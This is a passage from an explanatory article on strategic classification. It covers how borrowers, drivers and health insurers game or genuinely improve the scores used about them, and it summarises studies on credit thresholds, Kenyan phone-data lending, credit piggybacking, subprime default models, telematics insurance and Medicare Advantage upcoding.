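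In the main simulation, half the borrowers are good. A lender earns 10 on a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one. A loan is worth 50 to the borrower, who pays 1 to fake or 5 to improve. From every starting point that Couto and colleagues tried, all lenders ended up strict, all good borrowers paid to look better and all bad ones faked. Good borrowers face the same kind of burden as at the 650 threshold, so that result doesn't depend on people calculating well. Moderate lenders could also survive if more than five sixths of borrowers were good, because good loans then covered the losses on fakes.

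The outcome changed when moderate lenders could spot fakes better, with 96 per cent of starting points leading to moderate lenders, good borrowers who applied as they were, and bad borrowers who improved. Couto and colleagues also tried *recourse*, in which strict lenders tell the people they reject how to qualify. Most bad borrowers then improved, though good ones usually went on paying. From some starting points, the population went through a repeating cycle in which lenders relaxed, faking returned and lenders tightened again. Faster retraining did not always help lenders, and could lead to a state in which gaming by bad borrowers prevailed.

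### The dispute over secrecy

The lender could hide its threshold instead of raising it. If nobody knew what counted, nobody would game the score, and the lender could keep the threshold at 600 and impose no burden. Hardt and colleagues doubt the secrecy would last, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from past decisions. In Germany, a campaign called OpenSCHUFA collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the country's main credit score.

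People who know only part of the rule may still try to game it, and a small error in their guess can have large effects. Suppose the threshold is 650 but everyone believes it is 645. Good borrowers with true scores from 600 to 645 buy just enough points to reach 645, while those between 645 and 650 think they are safe and do nothing. The lender rejects both groups. A guess of 655 does far less harm, because most people just pay $20 too much and only those between 600 and 605 give up.

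In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the *price of opacity* as the accuracy a lender loses by hiding its rule. They estimated it with 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending site, and simulated borrowers who inferred the rule from other people's results. When each borrower saw only a few results, hiding the rule reduced the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. When each saw 4,096, it still reduced accuracy by about 4 points. When borrowers had little information, the lender rejected about half of the qualified borrowers it would have approved under a public rule.

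Ghalme and colleagues also used Prosper's social network to simulate what particular borrowers would learn from their contacts. One woman already qualified, but most of her contacts had been turned down, so she went to the trouble of making changes she didn't need. Another would have got her loan if she had left her data alone, but she changed them in the wrong direction and was turned down. People with few contacts are more likely to make such mistakes, so keeping the scoring rule secret can favour people with many.

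These results are evidence against one particular way of hiding a rule. Ghalme and colleagues' lender chooses a rule that would work well if everyone knew it, and then keeps it secret. In the example, the lender hides a threshold of 650, but a lender that expected secrecy to stop gaming would have chosen 600. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that the price of opacity can be negative, which means that the lender does better by hiding its rule. They also define "qualified" borrowers by whether Prosper gave them good risk scores, not by whether they repaid.

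Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied a lender that keeps changing its rule while applicants see only the old ones, just as students see last year's admission cut-offs. Applicants respond to an average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the lender's mistakes by a factor of the order of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. In other versions of the problem, the factor is the number of different starting profiles that people could disguise as the same one. This increase applies to a lender that is still learning. A lender that already had the right rule and never changed it would make no mistakes, because applicants could infer the current rule from the past ones.

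A lender can also reveal part of its rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), Hikri and Rosenfeld let it announce several possible rules, including the real one, and assume that people prepare for the worst. Suppose our lender says that its threshold is somewhere between 600 and 650, when it is really 600. The man at 570 can't afford to reach 650, so he stays put and the lender rejects him. The woman at 620 already qualifies but pays $120 to reach 650 and be safe. The lender makes no mistakes, but good borrowers waste as much money as they would if it had published 650. The lender also risks approving the man at 570 if he takes a chance and raises his score to only 600.

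Being vague about which features matter can help the lender more. Hikri and Rosenfeld give the example of a firm that tells job candidates it will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who are good at both need no preparation, while those who are good at only one must study the other or risk being tested on it. On artificial data built to show the effect, a rule designed for full disclosure was right 88.4 per cent of the time. Announcing two possible rules raised this to 94.5 per cent, and announcing three raised it to 99.2 per cent. With census records from Alabama and simulated responses, accuracy stopped rising after a certain amount of ambiguity, even when the decision-maker was free to add more. Hikri and Rosenfeld suggest that regulators could cap the ambiguity and let firms choose any level below the cap.

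The disagreement over secrecy therefore depends largely on what people do when they are unsure of the rule. If they don't change their features, secrecy protects the lender without hurting good borrowers. If they guess, secrecy can hurt both the lender and borrowers. If they prepare for the worst, partial disclosure may be better for the lender than full secrecy or full disclosure. These are all modeling assumptions, and simulated borrowers can't show which is right.

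Secrecy has another drawback that accuracy figures don't measure. A lender that hides its rule can't tell a rejected applicant what would have got her the loan. In Couto and colleagues' model, that information led bad borrowers to improve when lenders were strict. However, the researchers assumed that strict lenders could still spot fakes after explaining how to qualify. A lender that could do that would have much less reason to keep its rule secret.

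## Credit scoring: what borrowers and lenders do to the data

The best test so far of what disclosure does took place in Nairobi. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and paid them according to what an app inferred from how they used their phones. The app imitated Kenya's digital lenders, which offer small loans by phone and score applicants on records of their calls, texts and other phone use. By one 2018 estimate, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults owed money on such a loan.

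Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they gave rewards instead. A participant might learn on Wednesday that she could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed from that week's phone use that she was a high earner. Other participants could earn money for appearing to the app to be intelligent, married or good with technology. Average weekly payments were about the size of a typical digital loan, but a reward is a stronger incentive than a loan of the same size because the recipient keeps it.

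### What it costs to change a habit

To design a rule that would still work when people tried to game it, the researchers first had to measure how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks, participants received a flat payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, the researchers offered them money for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. A few offers deducted money instead. The researchers assigned the behaviour and the amount at random, so any difference in calls between people with high and low offers was probably due to the money.

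The table gives some of the estimated costs. A shilling was worth about one US cent at the time. The last column, calculated from the costs, shows how much an incentive of one cent per action would change a typical person's behavior in a week.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost (cents per action squared) | Change for one cent per action |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
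| Texts sent or received, 6pm to 10pm | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text her | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts are cheap to send, and a friend will usually answer one. Calls cost more, and getting additional people to text takes even more arranging. Complicated weekly measures, such as the daily variation in the number of texts, were harder to change than simple counts. Some useful features were easy to change, including the phone's average battery level, which was among the best predictors of income or intelligence.

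These costs enter the estimator through a model of each person's best response. The rule is linear. It pays α + β′*x*, where *x* is the list of her features, β is the list of payments per unit of each feature, and α is a fixed amount. Moving her features from their natural level *x*₀ to *x* costs her

½ (*x* − *x*₀)′ *C* (*x* − *x*₀),

where *C* is a matrix holding the costs in the table. The cost is quadratic, so changing a habit by 20 texts is four times as burdensome as changing it by 10. She keeps going until the next text costs her as much as it earns, which leaves her at

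*x** = *x*₀ + *C*⁻¹β.

When there is a single feature, a person changes it by the payment divided by the cost of changing it. The standard rule for spotting high earners deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, because high earners in the sample texted less. Dividing that by the cost, 0.035, gives about 11 fewer texts a week. Everyone here has a reason to adjust a little, unlike the loan applicants in the last section, who change nothing unless they can reach the threshold.

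People differ in how easily they can change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th, so after the rule takes effect, a low text count may indicate a high earner or just a person who is good at sending fewer texts. If everyone sent 11 fewer texts instead, the predictor could correct for it by changing the fixed amount.

A standard estimator chooses α and β to minimise the average of (*y* − α − β′*x*₀)², where *y* is the payment that the person's true income should earn. The robust estimator minimises the average of

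(*y* − α − β′(*x*₀ + *C*ᵢ⁻¹β))²,

where *C*ᵢ is the cost matrix for person *i*. A larger β now has a drawback as well as a benefit, since it makes more use of a feature but also gives people more reason to distort it. For income, the robust rule cut the deduction per text sent from 0.395 to 0.107 cents and dropped texts received. It added a small deduction for evening texts and barely changed the reward for making calls.

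### What disclosure did to the predictions

The researchers then tried both rules on participants. Some knew only what the app was trying to guess, while others also saw the rule and a calculator showing what they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts. The table shows the typical gap in dollars (the root mean squared error) between what the app paid people and what their true characteristics should have earned them, averaged over all the targets.

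| | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23 per cent. If a predictor disclosed its rule and switched to the robust one at the same time, its error would rise by 9.3 per cent, from $3.78 to $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues emphasise this comparison, which slightly favours the robust rule, because that rule's own error rose by 11 per cent when they disclosed it.

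Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's estimates differ between drafts. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) puts the two losses at 23 and about 8 per cent, and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) puts them at 17 and 6 per cent. The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* has the same dollar errors as the 2025 version, so 23 and 9.3 per cent are the figures to use. Both are imprecise, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points.

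The robust rule's advantage under disclosure is statistically significant for all targets combined, but for income alone it could easily be chance. The choice of targets may also have increased the advantage. In the 2026 appendix, the researchers explain that they favoured targets for which the two methods produced noticeably different rules, and acknowledge that these targets may be unusually sensitive to gaming. One target was the number of texts a person had sent in her first week, which phone records presumably predict well and anyone can easily distort. In contrast, the main phone features explained less than 3 per cent of the differences in income between participants. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to a rule than of how well phone data can predict income.

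It also provides some of the missing evidence on secrecy. Participants who knew only the target guessed the rule poorly. About 61 per cent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against what the rule rewarded, compared with 26 per cent when they could see the rule. For example, people trying to look like high earners seem to have texted more, though that estimate is too noisy to rely on. Their wrong guesses had little effect on accuracy. The standard rule's error was $3.78 when it was secret and $3.66 in the weeks when nobody had a reason to change their behaviour. This result is more favourable to secrecy than the simulations with Prosper loans, in which hiding the rule made the lender less accurate.

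But participants had only a week to respond to each offer, and the researchers never gave the secret version for a target to anyone who had already seen a rule for it. Real borrowers can apply repeatedly and learn from the results. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to generate data and spent several months studying which loans an African phone lender approved. He then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. The 2023 version of their paper adds that several lenders restricted their lending after borrowers manipulated their scores.

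A lender may not need a large experiment to do better than the standard rule if it knows roughly which features to distrust. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, mostly American online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule based on the guesses still removed most of the damage that disclosure did to the income predictions, but it made no real difference to the intelligence predictions.

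### Renting a credit history

Conventional credit scores rely on records that lenders supply, which are harder for a borrower to change than a text count. But a borrower can add someone else's record to her own. An American cardholder can name another person as an *authorised user*, who may use the card without being liable for the debt. The card's full history then usually appears on that person's credit file, including the years before she was added. Parents have long used this to give their children a credit history. Around 2007, companies began selling authorised-user status to strangers, a practice known as *piggybacking*. The customer pays a fee, part of which goes to a cardholder with a good record, and never receives the card or its number.

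The loophole came from a rule meant to help wives. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) explain in *Credit Where None is Due?*, a Federal Reserve study, that women complained in the 1970s that lenders reported joint accounts only in their husbands' names. Federal rules have since required lenders to report accounts on which a spouse is an authorised user, and to consider them when the spouse applies for credit. Lenders generally reported all authorised users without recording which ones were spouses, so a scoring model could not distinguish a wife who had managed the household card for 20 years from someone who had paid to be added to a card last week.

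Avery and colleagues estimated how much a rented history could raise a borrower's score. They took 232,467 credit records from 2003 and added to each a 16-year-old account with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no missed payments. They recalculated everyone's score with a model they had built to resemble commercial ones. On its scale, a score of 40 means that 40 per cent of people score the same or lower.

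The average gain was 6.9 points. People whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points, from an average of 37.9, and people with no more than two accounts of their own went from 44.6 to 64.0. More than a quarter of all subprime borrowers, whom lenders consider the riskiest, moved up to the next category or beyond. But among those with two or more recent missed payments, only 7.9 per cent moved up to the next category. A rented account therefore helps someone with a short credit record much more than someone with a bad one.

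These are estimates of the most a customer could gain, since few cardholders have an account that good to rent out. They also don't measure the lender's losses. The account purchases were simulated, so Avery and colleagues could not check whether people whose scores rose this way later defaulted.

In response, VantageScore, a competitor of the widely used FICO score, ignored authorised-user accounts, while FICO kept them but gave them less weight. Critics worried that women would lose out again. *A Change in the FICO Scoring System Seals the Gap for Authorized User Accounts* (2007) cites a survey in which 61 per cent of people who said they were authorised users were women.

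Avery and colleagues found less harm than this suggests. When they rebuilt their model without authorised-user accounts, authorised users' scores fell by only 0.30 points on average. Married women had almost exactly as many accounts of their own as married men, about 16.7, so most no longer depended on their husbands' records. Authorised users with few accounts of their own lost the most, about 5 points.

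Dropping the accounts also made the model very slightly less accurate. The loss was largest for people with short records, for whom a relative's account is some of the only evidence available. This result may already have been out of date when it was published, because the records ran from 2003 to 2004, before piggybacking became a business. Once strangers can buy access to an account, it reveals much less about the people listed on it.

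FICO has tried to keep the useful authorized-user accounts and discount the rented ones, but it does not disclose how it tells them apart. *Piggybacking to Boost FICO Scores*, a Credit.com article, speculates that it compares surnames and addresses or looks for cards with dozens of users. The secrecy makes sense because a broker who knew the test could look for cardholders who pass it. Microblink's *Credit Piggybacking* says that the practice continues because scoring models discount these accounts inconsistently, and that fraudsters use it to give invented people a credit history. Microblink sells identity checks, so it benefits if the problem seems large.

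### Disputing records and adding new ones

Borrowers can also try to remove bad records. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit bureau generally has 30 days to investigate a disputed item, and must correct or delete it if it is wrong or the bureau cannot verify it. This protects borrowers from other people's mistakes, but it also means that a record of a real missed payment can be deleted if the lender that reported it doesn't respond in time. Credit-repair firms therefore have a reason to dispute every negative item on a client's file.

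Most of the effort in gaming the score then goes into writing letters. A language model can write a different letter for every item in seconds, and similar tools can help forge a payslip or a bank statement. Easier letter-writing also helps people with real errors, many of whom might otherwise not bother to dispute them. A bureau that responds by treating all disputes with suspicion would leave more of those errors uncorrected, so it faces the same difficulty FICO had in telling wives from strangers.

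Other borrowers add information. A tenant who has never had a loan may have paid her rent on time for five years, and some scoring systems let her include those payments or connect her bank account. If her score goes up, the lender has learned something that was already true; she hasn't gamed the score or improved her behaviour. However, a model fitted to people who volunteer their records may be too optimistic about everyone else. A borrower can also use a loan from her sister, as in the example at the start, to make her bank account look healthier, unless the lender checks enough months to see the money arrive and leave.

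### When lenders stop looking

A borrower's features can also lose their meaning because the lender changes its behaviour. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied this in American subprime mortgages made between 1997 and 2006. Over that period, the share of these loans that lenders securitised, or bundled into tradable securities and sold to investors, rose from about 30 to almost 85 per cent.

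A mortgage lender can use two kinds of information. *Hard information*, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, is easy to record and pass on. *Soft information* is what a loan officer learns by asking questions, for instance that the applicant may soon lose her job or that the appraiser has inflated the price of the house. Investors who buy loans can't verify soft information, so they pay the same for any two loans with the same hard information. A lender that plans to sell a loan therefore gains nothing by paying an officer to find out more.

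Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and want to borrow the same share of their home's value. Eighty have a 10 per cent chance of defaulting, while the other 20 expect to lose their jobs and have a 50 per cent chance. A lender that keeps its loans interviews everyone and turns down the 20, so 10 per cent of its borrowers default. A lender that sells its loans skips the interviews and accepts all 100, of whom 18 default on average. A model fitted to the first lender's records predicts a default rate of 10 per cent for the second. The same score goes with a higher risk at the second lender, although none of the applicants has changed or hidden anything.

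Rajan and colleagues first looked for signs that lenders had stopped using soft information. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3 per cent of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50 per cent by 2006. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same score, especially quickly at low scores, where an interview should matter most.

They then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitised about 35 per cent of subprime loans. The model used the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and other terms of the loan. They estimated it separately for borrowers who had fully documented their income and assets and for those who hadn't. For each loan made from 2001 to 2006, they compared the model's predicted chance of default within two years with whether the borrower defaulted in that time.

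The model predicted too few defaults, and its errors grew as securitisation spread. The errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits, and smaller for those with full documentation, about whom an interview would have revealed less. Among loans made in 2006, the error was about a third smaller when the borrower's credit score was 70 points higher. As a check, the researchers fitted a model to the earliest poorly documented loans and used it to predict defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation took off. Its average error was close to zero.

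Falling house prices do not fully explain the model's errors, because it also underpredicted defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2004, while prices were rising. Rajan and colleagues refitted it on more recent loans and gave it the actual change in house prices in each state over the two years after the loan, which no lender could have known in advance. About half the error remained. Rating agencies used similar models, and in November 2007 Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans with no documentation by about 60 per cent.

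A later version of *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Seru, Rajan and Vig, 2015) adds that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased. This fits their explanation well, because a lender that has interviewed the borrower sets a rate that reflects what it learned, while a rate based mostly on the credit score adds little information beyond the score.

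The evidence that securitisation caused the models to fail is weaker than the evidence that they failed. Rajan and colleagues had no data on how much each lender securitised, so they compared years, and much else about the mortgage market changed between 1997 and 2006. All the loans in their data, even the early ones, ended up with investors, so their argument only works if lenders in the 1990s screened applicants carefully because they didn't know which loans they would have to keep. Default models have also failed in periods when private firms securitised hardly any mortgages, so private securitisation can't be the only cause.

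Borrowers may also have contributed. The share of loans without full documentation rose from about 25 to 45 per cent, which made it easier to overstate an income. Avery and colleagues mention a study by the rating agency Fitch that found authorised-user accounts on the files of borrowers who defaulted despite high scores. Lenders that check less are easier to deceive, and both lax checking and deception would appear in the data as more defaults at the same score.

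### What a higher score can mean

In Rajan and colleagues' data, the average credit score of subprime borrowers rose from 611 to 636 between 1997 and 2006, even as borrowers with a given score became riskier. Part of the increase probably came from a change in who borrowed rather than from individuals' scores rising, because lenders expanded most among people with scores above 620, a common cut-off.

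A person's score may rise because of gaming, improvement or a corrected mistake, and knowing the person's motive isn't enough to tell which. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania that Björkegren and colleagues cite, one of the five most common reasons for saving in a mobile-money account was to qualify for a larger loan. Someone who saves for this reason is trying to influence the lender, but she also builds savings that could help her repay.

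A lender could learn more by comparing borrowers whose scores recently rose to a given level with borrowers who have been at that level for longer. If the recent arrivals default more often, their scores probably overstate how much safer they have become. If both groups default at the same rate, the recent arrivals probably did become safer, or their earlier scores were too low. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison, because lenders and credit bureaus own the data and keep their scoring formulas private. Avery and colleagues had to build their own scoring model to study piggybacking. Even a lender can compare default rates only among people it approved.

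## Gaming or real improvement: evidence from insurance

Insurers can tell more easily than lenders whether a customer whose data improve has become safer. A car insurer records its customers' accidents regardless of how risky they looked when they signed up, so researchers can check whether accident rates changed along with the data.

### When a feature causes the outcome

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the example of a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or better engineers may simply contribute more. The company's records would look the same in both cases. But once applicants learn of the rule and contribute more, the company gets better engineers only if contributing builds skill.

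Miller and colleagues therefore judge a rule by what it does to the outcome. If *Y* is the outcome and *f* is the decision rule, the improvement that the rule encourages is

*I*(*f*) = E[*Y* after people respond to *f*] − E[*Y*],

where E is the average over everyone. They say that a rule encourages improvement if *I*(*f*) is above zero, and gaming otherwise. Because this is an average, some people may still game a rule that encourages improvement overall.

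A rule can pass this test without using any feature that causes the outcome. A score on a programming test doesn't make anyone a better engineer, but if cheating is hard, the easiest way to raise the score is to learn to program. Miller and colleagues prove this using quadratic costs like those in the Kenyan phone experiment. One feature, *X*, causes the outcome, which in turn causes another feature, *Z*, and their rule rewards only *Z*. The average improvement is −*C*₁₂, where *C*₁₂ is the entry in the cost matrix that links changes in *X* to changes in *Z*. When working on *X* makes *Z* easier to raise, *C*₁₂ is negative, so people improve even though the rule doesn't reward *X*.

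Whether people make a useful effort, then, depends on how much it improves their result for the work it takes. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when it improves the result enough. In the paper's main example, a teacher grades students on a test and homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework score, and an hour of study adds 2 points to each. If only the test counts, students cheat. If each counts for half, an hour of study adds 2 points to the final grade and an hour of either kind of cheating adds 1.5, so they study. Any weight on the test between one third and two thirds has the same effect.

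If an hour of study added only 1 point to each score, no weights would work. Study would add 1 point to the grade, while whichever kind of cheating raised the grade more would add at least 1.5. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved more generally that, for any number of activities and features, a rule can get people to put all their effort into a useful activity unless some mix of other activities would produce features at least as good with less effort. If some rule that never penalises better features can do this, a weighted sum can too.

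The teacher in this example knows that studying produces learning and copying doesn't. Miller and colleagues proved that nobody can reliably design rules for improvement without causal knowledge of this kind. A reliable procedure would find an improving rule whenever one exists and otherwise report failure. It could be used to look for a rule that raises engineers' skill when open-source contributions are the only thing they can change. If it finds one, contributions must cause skill. If it fails, and the two are directly linked, skill must cause contributions. Repeating the search for every linked pair of facts would reveal the direction of every causal link, which observational data alone generally cannot do. The procedure must therefore have causal information from another source, such as an experiment.

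The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average. It also doesn't rule out trial and error, since a company that tries out a rule and measures the results is running an experiment. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) avoids the need for a causal map by assuming that the original relationship between features and outcome still holds after people change their features. But this assumption excludes the kind of gaming that worries lenders. It would treat a woman who lowered her card balance with her sister's money as being as likely to repay as anyone else with a low balance.

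Knowing the causes can help a predictor a lot, at least in theory. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that use only features that cause the outcome. Suppose that everyone earning above $50,000 repays, nobody earning below $30,000 does, and family wealth, which the lender can't see, determines who repays in between. If everyone in the middle can manage the effort of raising their income to $50,000, a lender that approves only people who earn that much will make no mistakes. Some of them would have repaid anyway and make the effort for nothing, as in Milli and colleagues' work on social burden, but others become able to repay. Góis and colleagues tested their results only on artificial data, and they acknowledge that ignoring the other features loses useful information when hidden factors matter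 at every income.

### A driver who brakes gently for six months

Suppose an insurer puts a monitoring device in a woman's car for six months and uses the results to set her premium for the following years. She brakes gently until the device comes out, then goes back to her old habits. She has improved if the outcome being measured is accidents during those six months, but she has gamed the score if it is accidents in the years the discount covers. Since the insurer uses the score to price the later years, gaming fits its model better, although other road users were safer while the device was in.

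The braking record is ambiguous even during the six months. She may brake less sharply because she leaves more space in front of her, or because she drives through lights that are about to turn red. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) makes the general point that people often change a recorded feature by changing something unrecorded, which may or may not affect the outcome, so labeling the feature itself causal or non-causal can be meaningless.

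A driver's reason to keep up a better habit depends partly on how long its benefits last. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) models people who face a series of assessments. In the model, the effective cost of a unit of improvement is (1 − βγ)*c*⁺, where *c*⁺ is the immediate cost, β reflects how much people care about the future, and γ reflects how much of an improvement they retain (both are below 1). If improvement costs 5, gaming costs 3 and βγ is 0.5, the effective cost of improvement is 2.5, and a well-designed rule can encourage it. If a driver faces only one assessment, she gets no later benefit from improving, so improvement still costs 5 and gaming costs less.

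### What the claims of monitored drivers show

Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied more than a million customers of a large US car insurer in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. New customers could agree to plug in a device that recorded their mileage, night driving, high speeds and hard braking for up to six months. Those who agreed got about 4.6 per cent off their first premium, and later discounts or surcharges that depended on how they drove. The insurer told them what it tracked but not exactly how it calculated the discount.

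While being monitored, drivers made about 14 fewer liability claims per 1,000 drivers than otherwise similar customers who had declined monitoring. Part of this difference may be due to safe drivers being more willing to sign up (*selection*), and part to people driving more carefully because of the device.

To separate extra care from selection, Jin and Vasserman followed the same drivers after the device was removed. The monitored drivers' claims rose by about 9 per 1,000 relative to the change among unmonitored drivers, and a difference of about 5 per 1,000 remained. A difference due to selection would have persisted, so extra care explains the part that disappeared, 64 per cent of the original difference, and selection explains the rest. In later periods, when neither group had a device, their claims moved in parallel, which makes it less likely that an unrelated trend caused the rise.

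The extra care reduced claims by 23 per cent. Drivers had the device in the car for only 142 days on average, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that a full six months of monitoring would have reduced claims by about 30 per cent. These figures are for volunteers, and people who declined may have been less able to change how they drove. The study also can't separate the effect of the discount from that of being watched.

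Like the woman who braked gently for six months, these drivers were only temporarily more careful. Their claims went back up, and a test using their earlier speeding violations found no evidence that they had learned to drive more safely. The score still helped predict claims, though. Drivers whose scores were one standard deviation worse than average made 29 per cent more claims in the first period after monitoring.

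The score probably remained useful because drivers of different kinds improved by similar amounts. Jin and Vasserman found no systematic differences in the effect by customers' characteristics or by how much insurance they bought. If everyone improves by a similar amount, the ranking of drivers stays roughly the same, just as the Kenyan app could have corrected for everyone sending 11 fewer texts. The insurer could also see how many claims drivers with each score made after the device was removed, and set its discounts accordingly.

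Jin and Vasserman estimate that the programme was worth $13.30 a year per driver in the market, including those who never signed up. Consumers gained $11.60 and the insurer $7.90, while its competitors lost $6.20. Without the safer driving, the total would have been $4.80. Few people took part, however, and the estimates suggest the average customer would have needed to gain $93 to accept being monitored.

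A driver can respond to monitoring only if she knows about it. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting data on customers' locations and driving, including hard braking and speeding, and selling it without their informed consent. Some of it went to agencies whose reports insurers used to set premiums or refuse cover. Data collected this way may predict accidents better, because drivers aren't trying to look safer than they are. But monitoring that drivers don't know about can't encourage them to drive more carefully, and most of the benefit that Jin and Vasserman found came from safer driving.

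### Whether rivals should see the driving data

The insurer in the study kept its monitoring data to itself. A rule that made it share the data would help safe drivers get better offers elsewhere. But Jin and Vasserman simulated such a rule and found that the insurer would offer a smaller discount for signing up. It offers the discount because it expects to profit from those drivers later, and it would earn less from monitoring if rivals could use the data to attract the safest ones.

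| | Actual pricing | Most profitable pricing, data kept private | Most profitable pricing, data shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for signing up | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Share of the market monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Consumers' yearly gain per driver, compared with actual pricing | – | $4.70 | $2.20 |

Sharing the data lowers consumers' welfare only compared with the middle column, which shows prices the insurer never charged. Consumers do better in both simulations than they did in reality. That doesn't show that a sharing rule alone would have helped them, because the simulations also let the insurer choose more profitable prices than regulators and its own managers had allowed. Jin and Vasserman suggest a patent-like rule that would let an insurer keep new data private for a short time and then require it to share the data.

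The simulation assumes that rivals run no monitoring programmes of their own, which was true until the second half of 2016 in the three states that Jin and Vasserman used. By 2017, insurers with more than 60 per cent of the US market offered monitoring, so a rival that wants driving data can now also collect its own.

### Paying for recorded illness

In American health insurance, the insurer responds to the prediction. Medicare is the public programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. More than half of those eligible now get their cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each person, whatever care that person turns out to need.

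If the government paid private Medicare plans the same amount for every member, insurers would want only healthy customers. So it uses a formula to predict each person's cost from age, sex, recorded diagnoses and a few other facts, and pays more for those it expects to cost more. It fits the formula to data on people in traditional Medicare, where it pays doctors mostly for each service they provide. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, estimates that payments to private plans will total $615 billion in 2026.

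MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) includes an example based on the 2022 formula. An insurer received $6,726 a year for an 80-year-old man, based on his age and sex. A diagnosis of diabetes without complications added $1,284, for a total of $8,010. If the insurer also recorded vascular disease, it received another $3,620, or $11,630 in all, although recording the diagnosis changed neither his health nor the care he needed.

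*Upcoding* means recording more diagnoses, or more serious ones, so that the formula predicts higher costs. To find diagnoses, insurers can send someone to assess a customer's health, or search old medical records, sometimes with AI, for conditions that no doctor reported that year. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that diagnoses from these record searches raised payments for one in six customers.

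An illness raises the cost of a patient's care whether or not anyone records it. Recording an illness the patient doesn't have is therefore gaming, and often fraud. Recording a real illness that a doctor left out is harder to classify. It is similar to a tenant adding her rent payments to her credit file.

### Whether fuller records are more accurate

Doctors in traditional Medicare have little financial reason to record every condition, so some of the extra diagnoses in private plans must be real conditions that would otherwise go unrecorded. This is the insurers' best defence, and MedPAC accepts that more thorough recording is one cause of the difference.

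However, even accurate extra diagnoses lead to overpayment, because the government fits the formula to records from traditional Medicare, which are less complete. Suppose 20 of every 100 people have an illness that raises their yearly cost from $8,000 to $12,000, but doctors in traditional Medicare record it for only 10 of them. The other 10 raise the average cost of people without the diagnosis to $8,444. Under the formula, the government therefore pays $8,444 per person and another $3,556 for each recorded case. With 10 recorded cases, these payments add up to the true cost of $880,000. If a private insurer covers 100 identical people and correctly records all 20 cases, it receives about $915,600, or 4 per cent too much, because the basic amount already includes the cost of the cases that traditional Medicare misses.

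There is also evidence that recorded diagnoses exaggerate how much sicker private plans' customers are than people in traditional Medicare. Using medical records and laboratory results, Oseran and colleagues, cited by MedPAC, found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, although diabetes was. Yet Kronick and colleagues found that private plans reported obesity 96 per cent more often and moderate kidney disease 56 per cent more often. These comparisons can't show which diagnoses are false, but they suggest that much of the difference comes from how diagnoses are recorded.

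Researchers measuring upcoding face the same problem as Jin and Vasserman. If private plans' customers have higher risk scores, they may be sicker, or their insurers may record more diagnoses. The economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton therefore studied whole counties. When people move from traditional Medicare to private plans, the average health of everyone in the county stays the same, whoever moves. If the county's average risk score rises as more people join private plans, the likely cause is a change in recording. For example, if private plans' scores are 6 per cent higher for the same people, the county average should rise by about 1.2 per cent when another fifth of residents join. According to MedPAC's summary, Geruso and Layton found that scores rose about 6 per cent faster than in traditional Medicare in the first year after people joined a private plan, and about 2 per cent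 faster in the second. The method could mislead if a county's residents happened to become sicker as private plans grew.

MedPAC uses a simpler method for its yearly estimates. It assumes that people who match on age, sex, Medicaid eligibility, and whether they live in an institution are equally healthy on average in both systems. It then attributes the remaining difference in scores to how diagnoses are recorded.

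### How much upcoding costs

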